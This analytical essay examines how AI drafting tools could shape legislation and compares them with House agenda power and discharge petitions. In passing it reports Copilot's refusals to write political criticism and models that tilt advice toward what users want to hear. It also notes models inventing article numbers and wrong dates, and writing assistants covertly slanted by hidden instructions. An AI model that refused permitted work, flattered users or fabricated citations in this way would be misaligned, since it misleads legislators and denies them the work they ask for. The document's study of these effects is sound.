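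The mandate lasted less than a year. Youngkin's successor, Abigail Spanberger, rescinded his order and all guidance on the AI pilot, effective 1 July 2026 (Governor of Virginia, *Development and Review of State Agency Regulations*, 2026). Agencies must still review their regulations every four years, but they no longer have to use AI.

### The Byrd Bot

The Republican Study Committee, the main group of conservative Republicans in the House, built an AI tool to predict which proposals would break the Senate's Byrd rule on budget bills. Jodey Arrington, who chairs the House Budget Committee, called it the "Byrd Bot". The group used it to prepare a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, which it released on 13 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026).

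The developers trained the tool on thousands of documents about the rule. A member can use it to look for provisions that the Senate parliamentarian is likely to reject and to rewrite them so that she is more likely to allow them. In 2025, a tool that predicted her objection to the cut in the consumer finance bureau's funding could have suggested a safer figure for the first draft.

It is unclear whether the Byrd Bot can do this reliably. Arrington acknowledged to Deseret News (2026) that a model cannot fully capture the human side of the process. Applying the rule also requires judgement, and the parliamentarian gives much of her advice in private, so the written record may not explain why she objected. Nobody seems to have published a test of the tool's predictions against her decisions.

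Members who trust the Byrd Bot may drop an idea before anyone outside the group sees it, although the tool has no formal power to stop a proposal. Republicans can ignore its warnings, and the parliamentarian can object to text it has approved. Some Republicans also hoped to use its results to argue with the parliamentarian. August Pfluger, who chairs the group, wanted to see what standard was used in earlier decisions and ask for the same one. That could help hold an unelected official to her own precedents, but a tool that a party builds to support its case is not an impartial record of them.

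The Byrd Bot checks proposals against a rule that senators know about. A commercial chatbot can also screen requests, but according to its supplier's policies. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the version of Microsoft's Copilot that the House bought refuses to write criticism of political parties or politicians. That restriction covers political messages, and there is no evidence that Copilot has refused to draft a bill. If a chatbot refuses a request, the office can also use another approved chatbot or write the text itself.

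### Tools for human drafters in other countries

Several parliaments have chosen AI systems that help their staff handle legal text. Italy's Chamber of Deputies has backed a project called GENAI4LEX-B, which summarises amendments in committee and checks whether bills follow the official drafting standards. Stokel-Walker reports that Brazil's Chamber of Deputies is expanding Ulysses, a system that analyses and classifies legislative documents, and adding an internal chatbot. The chamber is also making it easier for staff to use Claude, Gemini and GPT. Staff could presumably ask these models to draft bill text, so the line between support and drafting is less clear in Brazil than in Italy.

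In 2025 New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, tested AI for writing first drafts of explanatory notes. These notes accompany a bill and describe what each clause does. The office's concerns included becoming too dependent on the technology and losing control of government data. An explanatory note is not law, but a legislator with little time may read it instead of the bill. A mistake in the note could therefore affect a vote even if human lawyers had written the bill correctly.

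None of these three systems appears compulsory. The institutions have disclosed that the projects exist, but readers cannot tell from that whether AI helped with a particular bill or note.

A recent case in Estonia suggests that AI can help check text that people have written. A member of the public built an AI tool that found errors in draft legislation. Mistakes in the law on online casinos were costing the government about €2 million a month in lost tax. The prime minister, Kristen Michal, has since encouraged parliament to consider using such tools to check bills. This one success does not show how many false alarms the tool raised, but a person can check whether each supposed error is real.

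### The United Arab Emirates' plan

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan for AI-assisted lawmaking. Its government announced in 2025 that it would use AI to draft new laws and review existing ones. The planned system would combine the country's laws with court judgments and data from public services, track the laws' effects and suggest changes. Officials projected that it could make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster, according to Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws*.

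The system was still under development in January 2026, when Maryam Al Hammadi, the secretary-general of the cabinet, said that authority and responsibility "must always remain firmly human" (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). She also said that the government had updated 90 percent of federal legislation, which she described as groundwork for the AI system.

The same month, the government published a white paper on the plan, written with the technology company Presight and the consultancy PwC. According to Pinsent Masons, the paper puts clear and consistent law ahead of faster law and calls for human oversight and transparency. These are only principles so far. Much will depend on how officials handle the system's suggestions, because the country's Federal National Council is mainly advisory and cannot block a law as a US chamber can.

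### How much AI-written text has become law

The table below separates the two adopted laws from the other measures and plans.

| Case | Latest known status | Who chose the tool | Compulsory? | Who reviews the text | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieu's resolution | Introduced, no vote | Lieu | No | Lieu's office | When he introduced it |
| Porto Alegre ordinance | Adopted law | Rosário | No | Rosário and the council | After it took effect |
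| Arizona HB 2394 | Adopted law, partly AI-written | Kolodin | No | Kolodin and the legislature | After the governor signed it |
| US House drafts | Drafts and bills, number unknown | Individual offices and outside groups | No | Aides, and House lawyers if asked | Usually never |
| US transportation rules | Plan, with one reported draft | Department leaders | Unclear | Department staff, then the White House | Through the press |
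| Virginia's reviews | Rescinded in July 2026 | The governor's office, for the pilot | Yes | State agencies | At the launch |
| Byrd Bot | Used for a budget proposal | Republican Study Committee | No | Members, then the parliamentarian if a bill reaches the Senate | When the plan came out |
| UAE system | In development | The cabinet | Unclear | Officials, according to the plan | At the announcement |

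Other adopted laws probably contain AI-written passages, but there seems to be no reliable count of them or of AI-drafted bills. The best available figure is from a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures, which found that 44 percent of state legislative staff used AI in their work in 2025, up from 20 percent in 2024. That figure covers any use of AI, including tasks other than drafting laws, such as summarising a report.

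Counting AI-drafted laws requires a rule for what to include. Porto Alegre's ordinance clearly qualifies, but Arizona's law would not if the rule required a model to have written most of the text, even though AI wrote one of its important definitions. Legislators would also have to disclose that they used AI, and McQue found no regulations that limit the use of AI to write laws or require a human to draft them.

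Text-matching software would not solve the problem. The journalists who traced copied bills in 2019 could compare them with the interest groups' model bills. A chatbot usually writes something new for each request, so there is no original to match.

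## Does an AI drafting system hold the same kind of power?

An AI drafting system cannot keep a bill from a vote, so it lacks the main power of a committee chair or a Speaker. It has some power over wording, which under some conditions could move a law as far as a take-it-or-leave-it offer would. The size of this effect depends mostly on how hard it is for lawmakers to get a different draft and whether they notice that they need one.

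### What a drafting tool can and cannot do

A committee chair who opposes a minimum wage bill can refuse to schedule it, and the sponsor can't simply take it to a friendlier committee. If a chatbot refuses to draft the same bill, the sponsor can try another chatbot, ask the House's drafting lawyers or write it herself. Drafting tools are not gatekeepers in Crombez and colleagues' strict sense, and neither are the drafting lawyers.

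Chatbots also seem to refuse few requests for political writing. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, gave six models 107 policy proposals ahead of Sweden's September 2026 election and asked for essays, speeches, policy briefs and similar texts about each one. The models refused in 0.9 percent of about 146,000 responses. They can refuse requests for voting advice more often. In an experiment during Japan's February 2026 election, Miyazaki and Hall found that models refused to recommend a party between 0 and 20.2 percent of the time, depending on the model. Neither study included requests to draft bills, but refusing would be a poor way to block a bill, because the member would notice the refusal at once.

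Leaving something out is harder to spot. Suppose an aide asks for five ways to raise the incomes of low-paid workers, and the chatbot lists tax credits, training, child care, housing aid and cheaper transport. The list omits the minimum wage, so the aide may never consider it, even though the chatbot has not refused to discuss it. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* raises this concern about advisers who use chatbots to develop proposals. Such an omission resembles Bachrach and Baratz's second face of power, in which an issue never comes up for decision.

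A human adviser's list would also leave things out, but an adviser usually works for one office, and advisers in other offices may have different ideas. If hundreds of offices use the same chatbot and it tends to omit the same option, that option could disappear from many discussions at once. The House drafting office also serves hundreds of members, but it has a legal duty to stay impartial.

| Who | Can stop a vote? | Influence on the text | Duty to the member | How a member gets round it |
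|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee chair | Usually | Normally picks the text the committee works from | None | A discharge petition or pressure from party leaders |
| House drafting lawyers | No | Turn the member's request into a bill | Impartiality and confidentiality, by law | Gets the text elsewhere |
| Interest group with a model bill | No | Writes the whole text in advance | None | Ignores the model bill |
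| AI drafting system | No | Fills in whatever the request leaves open | Depends on the supplier's terms | Uses another tool, a lawyer or her own text |

### The cost of another draft

The spending line from earlier can show how a drafter with no formal power might still move a law. The example is invented. Existing law sets spending at 30 million dollars, and the median member wants 50 million. She asks an AI system for a bill, and the draft would spend 50 + *d* million. She could get another draft that spends exactly 50 million, but the time and trouble would be as bad for her as a law that missed her ideal by *c* million.

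She accepts the first draft if it passes two tests. First, *d* must be no larger than *c*, or it would be worth getting another draft. Second, *d* must be no larger than 20, or she would rather keep existing law.

If *c* is 10, she would keep a draft at 60 but replace a draft at 65, and the law would then end up at 50. If *c* is close to zero, the law ends up at 50 whatever the first draft contained. If *c* is 20 or more, the draft can go as high as 70, which is also the most a committee could get with a final offer when existing law is at 30.

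These figures are upper limits. A committee that wanted 70 would always propose the limit, but a chatbot has no such target unless someone has given it one, so its draft might come out at 53 or 46. The difficulty of getting another draft determines how large a slant or mistake can survive, but not its direction.

The spending figure also represents details that are harder to notice than a number, such as a definition of "household" that raises the programme's cost by 10 million.

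### What makes another draft expensive

Ordinarily *c* should be low, because an aide can ask a second chatbot in minutes. It rises if a legislature requires its members to use one system, much as Virginia briefly required its agencies to use AI when reviewing regulations. If a rule requires AI but doesn't specify the system, an office that dislikes one product can choose another.

A deadline has a similar effect. A member who has a month before the vote can ask the House lawyers for a new draft. If the vote is tomorrow morning, she may have to accept the tool's draft or give up on the bill until the next session. A drafting tool should therefore have the most influence at the end of a session, when committees are also strongest.

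Replacing the tool's drafts may also slowly become harder as people come to rely on it. An office that uses a chatbot for every bill has less reason to hire an aide who can write bills, and its existing aides get less practice. After a few years, a draft that once took an afternoon to replace might take a week and an outside lawyer. The House drafting office would face the same problem if members stopped asking for its lawyers and it trained fewer of them as a result.

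A second chatbot is also of little use if it makes the same choices as the first. In the spending example, suppose asking another chatbot costs the member only 1, but it also produces a draft at 60. She gains nothing by asking it, so her real alternative is a lawyer, at a cost of 10.

Rival models seem to share some tendencies. When Bruinsma and colleagues asked for texts without saying which side to take, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral produced similar patterns of support across the 107 proposals. ChatGPT usually wrote balanced text, and Grok differed most. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok's texts averaged 1.2 on a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), while the average for the others was close to zero. An aide using Claude who wanted a second opinion on migration would learn more from Grok than from Gemini.

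Apart from Grok's, the models' texts on average supported both introducing a third legal gender and repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act. These proposals are ideologically opposed, so ideology alone does not explain the tendencies the models shared. The texts may have favoured whatever the request mentioned. These results are provisional because Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the texts, and the researchers had not finished checking its classifications against human judgements.

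The models were also easy to direct. They argued that a proposal was bad at least 97 percent of the time when asked to, and that it was good between 83 and 93 percent of the time, depending on the model. A member who knows what she wants can therefore mostly get it by saying so, and the models' shared tendencies matter most on points she has not thought about.

Different companies' models can also favour the same positions because they draw on the same sources. Miyazaki and Hall tested five models from three companies, and the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party for voter profiles with left-leaning views. Stanford APARC, a research centre on the Asia-Pacific, reports that the researchers traced this to the information the models could access.

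The most serious case is a choice that nobody notices. The member believes that the draft sets spending at 50, so she sees no reason to request another, however easy it would be to get. The second limit in the example also fails, because she compares existing law with what she thinks the draft contains. She could vote for a law that sets spending at 75, which she would like less than the existing 30.

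A draft may be especially hard to doubt if the system tells its user what she hopes to hear. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a theoretical paper, models an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off its user feels. This AI tilts its advice toward what the user would like to believe. A user who expects this can correct for the predictable part of the tilt, but she still learns less than she would from an adviser that aimed only for accuracy. A sponsor who asks a chatbot whether her bill would work should probably expect some of the same tilt.

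### Experiments on writing with AI

Several experiments have tested whether people notice and resist slanted writing help. The participants were all members of the public writing short opinion pieces, not legislators writing bills.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published two experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some used an autocomplete tool that the researchers had set up to favour testing. These people's opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the tool's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggested text. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

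The second experiment had 1,097 participants, whose opinions the researchers had recorded weeks earlier. The participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and again their opinions moved toward the tool's position. Most of those who saw slanted suggestions considered the tool reasonable and balanced. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards reduced the shift.

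Half a point is a lot for one short essay, but the experiments measured only the immediate effect. It may fade within days.

Agenda power depends more on which subjects people write about than on the opinions they express. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) examined this in 1,291 writing sessions about whether social media is good for society, using an AI assistant they had told to be either positive or critical. People who saw at least one suggestion on a subject, such as addiction or loneliness, had about four times the odds of covering it. If 20 percent of people would otherwise have mentioned loneliness, that would raise the share to about 50 percent. When the researchers counted only the words people typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise 20 percent to about 29 percent.

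Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions. One said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the suggestions. Another disliked the assistant's praise of social media and wrote rebuttals, so the assistant still influenced the subject of the essay. Participants generally felt in control because they could reject any suggestion, but they could not choose which suggestions they saw. Bhat and colleagues compare this to how news organisations influence which issues the public thinks about.

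The researchers caution that their work is not strictly causal. The assistant based its suggestions on what people had already typed, so someone about to discuss addiction may have been more likely to see a suggestion about it. The stronger evidence is that people randomly assigned the critical assistant wrote more about harms, and people assigned the positive one wrote more about benefits.

In both of those studies, the researchers had deliberately slanted the tool. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT without telling them to slant the text. In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals. A model then wrote a version from each person's numerical rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the person could edit that version until it was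 right.

People edited the AI's version only 23 percent of the time, and they preferred it to their own in 63 percent of cases. About 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. When writers had used AI, these readers rated their opinions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and rated the writers 7.8 points more confident. No two models had significant effects in opposite directions on any quality that readers rated, so switching models would not have helped much.

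Most writers said they did not want to seem more extreme. Yet in a follow-up study of 669 people, warnings that AI might have this effect did not reliably change how often they edited the text or preferred it. They may have accepted the effect in exchange for clearer writing. *Reactive Writers* and this study suggest that the right to change a text offers limited protection if people are already happy with how it reads.

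The model's changes were also roughly twice as large when it worked from bullet points as when it revised a full paragraph, averaged over the qualities that readers scored on the 100-point scale. Congressional aides often send drafters bullet points, so a chatbot that turned them into a bill would have a lot to fill in.

Warnings may work better in conversation than in autocomplete. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning gave people some protection when they then talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Autocomplete suggestions might be harder to resist because they appear in the middle of the writer's own sentence, whereas arguments in a conversation plainly come from the chatbot.

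Legislators would probably resist some of these effects better than the participants did. They often have firm views and public records on issues such as the death penalty, and their opponents look for mistakes. But few members have firm views on how benefit rules should apply to someone who changes jobs mid-month, and a default on such a question could stay in the bill without changing anyone's opinion.

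### What is known about legislators

The evidence about legislators themselves is thin. *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, a post on Decker's blog, finds that members of Congress have widely adopted AI but that the bills they propose are no different. The members are also no more productive, once Decker accounts for how productive they were before. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots are already pushing bills in a new political direction. It is weaker evidence about whether they are changing details, because a measure of a bill's ideological content would probably miss a changed definition or starting date.

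Legislators may also receive AI-written text without knowing it. The Social Science Research Council cites a 2023 study by Kreps and Kriner which found that legislators largely could not tell machine-written messages from human ones. The study covered messages sent to legislators rather than draft laws, and an aide may find it easier to recognise a badly drafted bill.

In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) asked six models to write the official memorandum explaining the reasons for each of 15 real Romanian law proposals. Each model wrote each memorandum five times, for 450 texts in all, and another AI model scored each text from 1 to 5 on how close it came to the real memorandum. The study did not test any legislators, and the models did not write the proposals themselves.

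Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged about 4.6, while three of Meta's Llama models averaged between 3.8 and 4.0. All six did best on routine proposals, such as those that put European Union directives into Romanian law. They did worst on unusual proposals, such as one to set aside money for a particular religious institution, because they tended to give plausible reasons that were not the sponsors'.

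Claude Haiku 4.5 was good at finding the right kinds of argument but sometimes supported them with invented article numbers or wrong dates. Lucau and Voicu call this a "competence trap", because people are less likely to check a text that looks professional. That seems a realistic danger for busy aides, although their study did not include any.

The study concludes that the main risk to legislators is a model's ignorance of the political context, rather than a steady ideological bias. It provides good evidence of the first problem but little evidence about the second, because none of its scores measured political lean. The scores are also rough, since the AI judge never gave less than 3 and tended to give longer texts higher marks. The sample was also small, at 15 proposals.

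If the same pattern holds for bills, AI drafts could make unusual proposals more conventional. A member who wants a new kind of child care programme might get one that resembles existing programmes, along with a convincing explanation. Human drafters may also favour familiar designs, but they can ask why the member wants something different.

### Whose power is it?

The developer can change a model's tendencies for every customer at once, and legislators would find the change hard to detect. Lucau and Voicu point out that a politician can't inspect the data or procedures that produced a model, and that its biases can change from one version to the next. A developer would still struggle to influence one clause of one bill, because it doesn't know which of millions of requests will become law, but it would be easier to bias the model's drafting in general on a subject the developer cares about.

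The risk of a biased draft is most obvious when the bill regulates AI. In 2023 Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, used ChatGPT to help write a bill that would have regulated ChatGPT and similar models. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) reports that the bill included a notice telling readers to blame its human authors, not the model, for any errors. Nobody seems to have shown that the model favoured its developer. But a careful legislature would closely check a drug safety bill first drafted by a drug company, and the same caution makes sense here.

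In the spending example, the developer affects how far the draft is from 50, while the buyer affects how hard it is to get another draft. A chamber's administrators can approve several chatbots or only one, and they can keep paying for lawyers or decide that software has made the lawyers unnecessary. By limiting the alternatives, they could give a mediocre tool considerable power without having any view on the bills it drafts.

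Whoever writes the instructions may have the most direct power. This includes the aide who types the request and whoever writes the standing instructions that a system follows for every user. In the autocomplete experiments, the researchers used hidden standing instructions to slant the suggestions, and most participants did not notice. A company that sells a drafting tool, or a party that builds one for its members, could do the same. The aide's power is more ordinary, though an aide who no longer needs a lawyer has one fewer person asking what the member wants.

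Sometimes the influence may belong to nobody. If the researchers' explanation is right, the three companies' models in the Japanese experiment could have recommended the Communist Party without anyone at those companies preferring it. Debnam's objection to Bachrach and Baratz applies here. A drafting tool's accidental tendency is closer to a general bias than to deliberate control, and calling it anyone's power could lead people to look for a culprit when there isn't one.

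The law can still change when nobody intended the change. Rabanos and Spaić argue that a text produced without any intention can be law, and that people can interpret it to derive legal rules. Porto Alegre's 30-day deadline for replacing a stolen water meter binds the city even if no person thought of it. A drafting tool's accidental tendency can also give someone power later. A party leader who learns that the chamber's tool usually leaves out enforcement provisions, and keeps the tool for that reason, uses agenda power in the same way as a chair who leaves a bill unscheduled.

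### Could AI make legislatures stronger?

*AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) predicts that AI will increase lawmakers' power over the executive branch. When Congress passes a vague law, government agencies fill in the details, so they have less to decide when Congress writes the details itself. Detailed laws take a lot of expert work, which Congress is short of and AI could supply cheaply. Sanders and Schneier think one AI tool could do as much for an office as several extra staff.

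They also expect lawmakers to want more detail. They cite a study that found major laws enacted between 1993 and 2014 were 65 percent more complex when one party controlled Congress and the other held the presidency. A Congress that distrusts the president has good reason to leave him little discretion. The *Loper Bright* ruling gives Congress another reason to be specific.

This argument is compatible with the worry about drafting tools. Suppose Congress passes a vague law, and an agency uses its discretion to spend 65 million dollars when the median member wants 50. With AI, Congress could pass a detailed law, but the draft has an unnoticed slant that sets spending at 60. The tool has moved the law away from what the median member wanted, but she is still better off than under the agency. If the agency would have chosen 55, the detailed law leaves her worse off.

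More detail also means more to check, because a bill that specifies 200 things contains more choices that the sponsor never made than a bill that specifies 20. Software could help. Sanders and Schneier give the example of an insurance bill that lists types of disaster many times and leaves one out once, which an AI reviewer could catch. But a check for inconsistencies would miss a default that nobody wanted if the bill applied it consistently.

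AI also does nothing about the political reasons for vague laws, which Sanders and Schneier acknowledge. A tool that offers fifty precise wordings may not help senators who can agree only on a vague one. Agencies can use AI too, as the US transportation department plans to, so they may fill the remaining gaps faster than before. Decker's finding that members of Congress are no more productive suggests that the shift Sanders and Schneier expected has not yet happened in Congress.

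Sanders and Schneier's case seems stronger for state legislatures. For a part-time legislator with no staff, the alternative to a chatbot may be a lobbyist's model bill, whose slant is deliberate. They concede that developers or legislators could also manipulate AI-written laws, but they think the risks are not dramatically different from those of lobbying today. The legislator can at least tell a chatbot to make changes that the lobbyist would refuse, though she has to know what to ask for and has no staff to advise her.

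## Could something like a discharge petition apply to AI-drafted legislation?

A rule modelled on the discharge petition could help lawmakers when an AI system refuses to draft a bill they already want. It would not help with options the system never suggested, because members cannot sign a petition for a proposal they do not know about. Lawmakers who are free to use another chatbot or ask a lawyer would rarely need such a rule.

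### How 218 members force a vote

A bill must spend 30 legislative days in committee before any member can file a discharge petition with the Clerk of the House, according to a Congressional Research Service guide updated in February 2026. A legislative day is usually a day on which the House meets, so recesses don't count and the wait can last for months. Members sign by hand at the front of the chamber and cannot send an aide or sign online, Manríquez (2026) reports in Migrant Insider. The Clerk publishes the names every day, and members can withdraw theirs until the 218th signature, which freezes the list.

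After seven more legislative days, any signer can announce that she wants a vote, and the Speaker has to schedule it within two legislative days. The House debates for 20 minutes and votes on whether to take the bill from the committee. If it agrees, a signer can move to take up the bill at once. The process takes up to 39 legislative days, plus however long it takes to collect the signatures. Nobody can use it in the last six days of a session.

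A petition for the bill itself has some weaknesses. The committee can end the effort by sending the bill to the floor before the vote, where it may sit until the leaders schedule it. The House must also take up the bill as its sponsor introduced it, under standing rules that the supporters don't control. If the bill raises or spends money, for example, members can offer any relevant amendment.

For these reasons, supporters now usually write their own special rule and petition to discharge the Rules Committee from considering it. The special rule has to wait only seven legislative days, as long as the bill it concerns has already been in committee for 30. The rule also remains usable if the committee releases the bill. Besides getting the bill past the committee, the signers can write the rule to bar amendments, so that the House must accept or reject the bill without changes.

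The special rule can even supply the bill's text. The Clerk of the House's *Discharge Petition No. 9* (2025) concerns H.R. 185, a bill "to advance responsible policies", but Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, filed the petition to force the release of government files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and he put the wording he wanted in his special rule. A Democrat's petition had named the same bill four months earlier. Members presumably chose H.R. 185 because it had already spent the required 30 days in committee, so they could start with the shorter wait.

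### The number of signatures and who can see them

The discharge rule the House adopted in 1924 required 150 signatures. The House raised the threshold to 218 in 1925, lowered it to 145 in 1931 and returned it to 218 in 1935.

A discharge petition needs 218 signatures even when seats are vacant. In September 2026, a petition for the American Dream and Promise Act, which would protect some immigrants from deportation, had 217. The House had 433 sitting members when it voted on another bill that November, so 217 would have been a majority of them. But the petition needed one more Republican to sign, and in December IBTimes UK's *Jeffries Sets Out Democrats' First Priorities* reported that it was still one signature short.

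Until 1993 the Clerk kept the signers' names secret unless a petition succeeded. A member could tell voters that he supported a bill and then quietly refuse to sign its petition. James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, used a discharge petition to force a vote on publishing the names, and the House agreed to publish them.

Publishing signatures lets voters check what members do, but it also lets party leaders see whom to pressure. The insurance magazine Leader's Edge (2026) argues that the last members to sign take the greatest risk, because early signers can claim they never expected the petition to succeed. It also notes that members can now file petitions purely to take a public stand.

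The signatures on a 2026 discharge petition fit this account. The petition was for a bill that would speed up the first contract talks after workers form a union. The Clerk of the House's *Discharge Petition No. 19* (2026) lists 40 signatures on 20 April, the day Donald Norcross of New Jersey filed it, and 199 by the end of the month. All but one of those 199 members were Democrats. The last 19 signatures, six of them from Republicans, took nearly three more weeks.

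Since 1935 only about 4 percent of 676 petitions have collected enough names, and seven bills have become law this way, according to Brookings figures in Leader's Edge. These figures understate the procedure's power, because some sponsors never expected to succeed and leaders sometimes gave way before a petition had run its course. Don Wolfensberger, a former staff director of the Rules Committee, gives a fuller count in an article excerpted by the Dreier Roundtable. Members filed 563 petitions between 1931 and 2002. The House adopted 26 of them and took up another 42 by other means, for a combined 12 percent. That share may overstate the procedure's power, since the leaders might have scheduled some of those 42 anyway.

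Leaders who allow a vote before a petition succeeds can also keep control of the terms. In 2018 an immigration petition reached 216 signatures, and the Rules Committee responded with its own special rule for the bill, as an earlier version of the Congressional Research Service guide describes. The House then defeated the bill.

### The record of 2024 to 2026

Only two discharge petitions reached 218 signatures between 1995 and 2022. One led to a campaign finance law in 2002, and in 2015 the other helped renew the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports. Two more succeeded in 2024, leading to laws on tax relief for disaster victims and on Social Security benefits for people with certain public pensions.

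The Congress of 2025 and 2026 set a record. In May 2026 Norcross's petition became the eighth to reach 218 signatures, according to Axios' *Mike Johnson gets bypassed more than any past speaker*. Roll Call's *Veterans benefit bill gets 218 signatures on discharge petition* (2026) reports that a ninth, for the Major Richard Star Act, reached that number on 15 September. That bill would let more combat-injured veterans collect full military retirement pay on top of disability benefits. The second Epstein petition followed on 11 November. The total must have been at least ten, although ABC Audio (2026) still gave it as eight that day. The Clerk had numbered 28 petitions by then, so more than a third had succeeded.

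The first Epstein petition shows how much control over timing a Speaker keeps. Massie filed it on 2 September 2025. Adelita Grijalva, an Arizona Democrat, won a special election on 23 September, but Speaker Mike Johnson did not swear her in until 12 November, when the House returned from a long break during a government shutdown. She added the last signature to the petition that day.

The Washington Times (2025) reported that the petition's rules would have delayed a vote until early December, but Johnson decided to hold one the following week. The House passed the bill by 427 to 1 under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that requires two-thirds support. President Trump, who had opposed the bill before changing his mind, signed it into law.

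Massie filed another petition on 31 August 2026, after the Justice Department withheld or blacked out many of the files. His new bill would let Epstein's survivors, members of Congress and state attorneys general sue the US attorney general over unlawful withholding. All 214 Democrats signed, along with four Republicans who were leaving Congress. Johnson again allowed a vote under suspension, and the House passed the bill by 419 to 4 on 1 December, according to WSB Radio. Massie expected the Senate to approve it without a recorded vote. The bill dies if the Senate does not act before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

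In each case, far more Republicans voted for the bill than had signed the petition. Figures marked "at least" are based on the assumption that every Democrat voted yes.

| Bill | Republicans who signed | Republicans who voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| First Epstein bill | 4 | At least 213 |
| Union contracts | 7 | 28 |
| Major Richard Star Act | 5 | At least 178 |
| Second Epstein bill | 4 | At least 205 |

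The gap may overstate how many members had wanted a vote, because once a bill on the Epstein files or injured veterans reaches the floor, a member may vote for it just to avoid explaining a no. The union bill is better evidence because most Republicans opposed it, so party pressure was to vote no. The figure of 28 comes from Rob Bresnahan, a Republican who signed, in the Washington Examiner's *How the once-rare ‘discharge petition’ is frustrating House GOP leadership* (2026). If he is right, at least 21 Republicans supported the bill but left others to force the vote.

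Johnson's allies found ways to limit the petitions' effect. Anna Paulina Luna's petition to let members with newborn children vote by proxy reached 218 signatures in 2025, but the House shelved her proposal and adopted a weaker arrangement for pairing absent members with present ones. The day before the House voted on the Star Act, Republicans passed a rival bill that would pay for the same increase by lowering some future veterans' benefits for tinnitus and sleep apnea. It passed on a voice vote, and according to Boston 25 News' *House approves bill to boost compensation for many veterans*, Democrats complained that they had no chance to ask for a recorded vote. The House still passed the Star Act, 392 to 18.

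The Senate has been a bigger obstacle. By June 2026 the House had passed six bills whose petitions had succeeded, including ones on health insurance subsidies, aid to Ukraine and protection for Haitian migrants. Only the first Epstein bill had become law. The Star Act and the second Epstein bill bring the House total to at least eight, and there is no sign that another has become law. A petition can get a bill past those who control the House's agenda, but it gives the bill's supporters no power over the Senate or the President.

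### A narrow majority or a weak Speaker?

Massie attributed the successes mainly to the narrow Republican majority. When he spoke to NOTUS in late 2025, the House had 219 Republicans and 213 Democrats, so a petition that every Democrat signed needed only five Republican signatures. At the start of Trump's first term it would have needed 24, according to No Labels' *Why discharge petitions are gaining traction in today’s House*.

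But earlier narrow majorities did not produce anything similar. Democrats won the House by 222 seats to 213 in 2020, and no petition reached 218 signatures in that Congress. Republicans won it by the same margin in 2022, and two petitions reached 218. The Export-Import Bank petition succeeded in 2015 even though Democrats held only 188 seats, so at least 30 Republicans must have signed. A narrow majority makes a petition easier, but some of the majority's members still have to want the vote enough to defy their leaders.

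Johnson's strict control of the floor may have given them more reason to. Massie complained that members had fewer chances to offer amendments than under the previous Speaker, Kevin McCarthy. The Rules Committee barred all amendments on about 84 percent of the measures it sent to the floor in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Influence shrinks as House limits members power to change bills* (2026). The committee issued 95 of these closed rules that year, compared with 115 in the previous two years combined. A member who cannot amend the leaders' bills may see a petition as the best way left to get a vote on an idea.

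Members also had less to fear if they were leaving Congress, as all four Republicans who signed the second Epstein petition were. Of the four who signed the first, only Lauren Boebert will remain in Congress in 2027. Marjorie Taylor Greene resigned, Nancy Mace ran for governor and lost, and Massie lost his primary to a candidate whom Trump supported. The petition was not the only reason for these departures, but a Republican considering signing the next one could reasonably take Massie's defeat as a warning.

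The next Congress will provide a partial test. Democrats will hold more than 250 seats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026), so a petition backed by every Republican would need at least 34 Democrats. If petitions almost stop succeeding, the size of the majority probably mattered a great deal. But the Speaker will change at the same time, which could also affect how many petitions succeed.

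The rules could change too. Johnson raised the idea of making petitions harder to use in 2025, and the majority leader, Steve Scalise, said he wanted a higher threshold for many such motions. Their party will be in the minority when the new House adopts its rules in January 2027. The House Rules Committee's *Member Day Hearing on Proposed Rules Changes for the 120th Congress* (2026) invited members' ideas for 2 September, but no proposal to change the discharge procedure seems to have become public.

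### How a petition weakens a block

In the earlier spending example, the majority wanted to spend 50 million dollars and the committee wanted to spend 70 million. When the majority couldn't force a vote, the committee could protect any existing law that spent between 50 and 90 million. When the majority could force a vote, but found it worth the trouble only if spending would move by more than 15 million, the committee could protect only laws that spent between 50 and 65 million.

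In the example of ten programmes with spending at 5, 15 and so on up to 95, the committee blocked changes to the programmes at 55, 65, 75 and 85, and average spending was 58. With the petition, the majority would force votes on the programmes at 75 and 85 and cut both to 50. It would gain only 5 from a vote on the programme at 55, which is less than the cost. At 65 the gain and the cost are equal, so suppose it doesn't force a vote there either. Average spending falls to 52. The petition unblocks only half of the blocked programmes but removes three-quarters of the committee's effect on spending, because it unblocks the ones furthest from what the majority wants.

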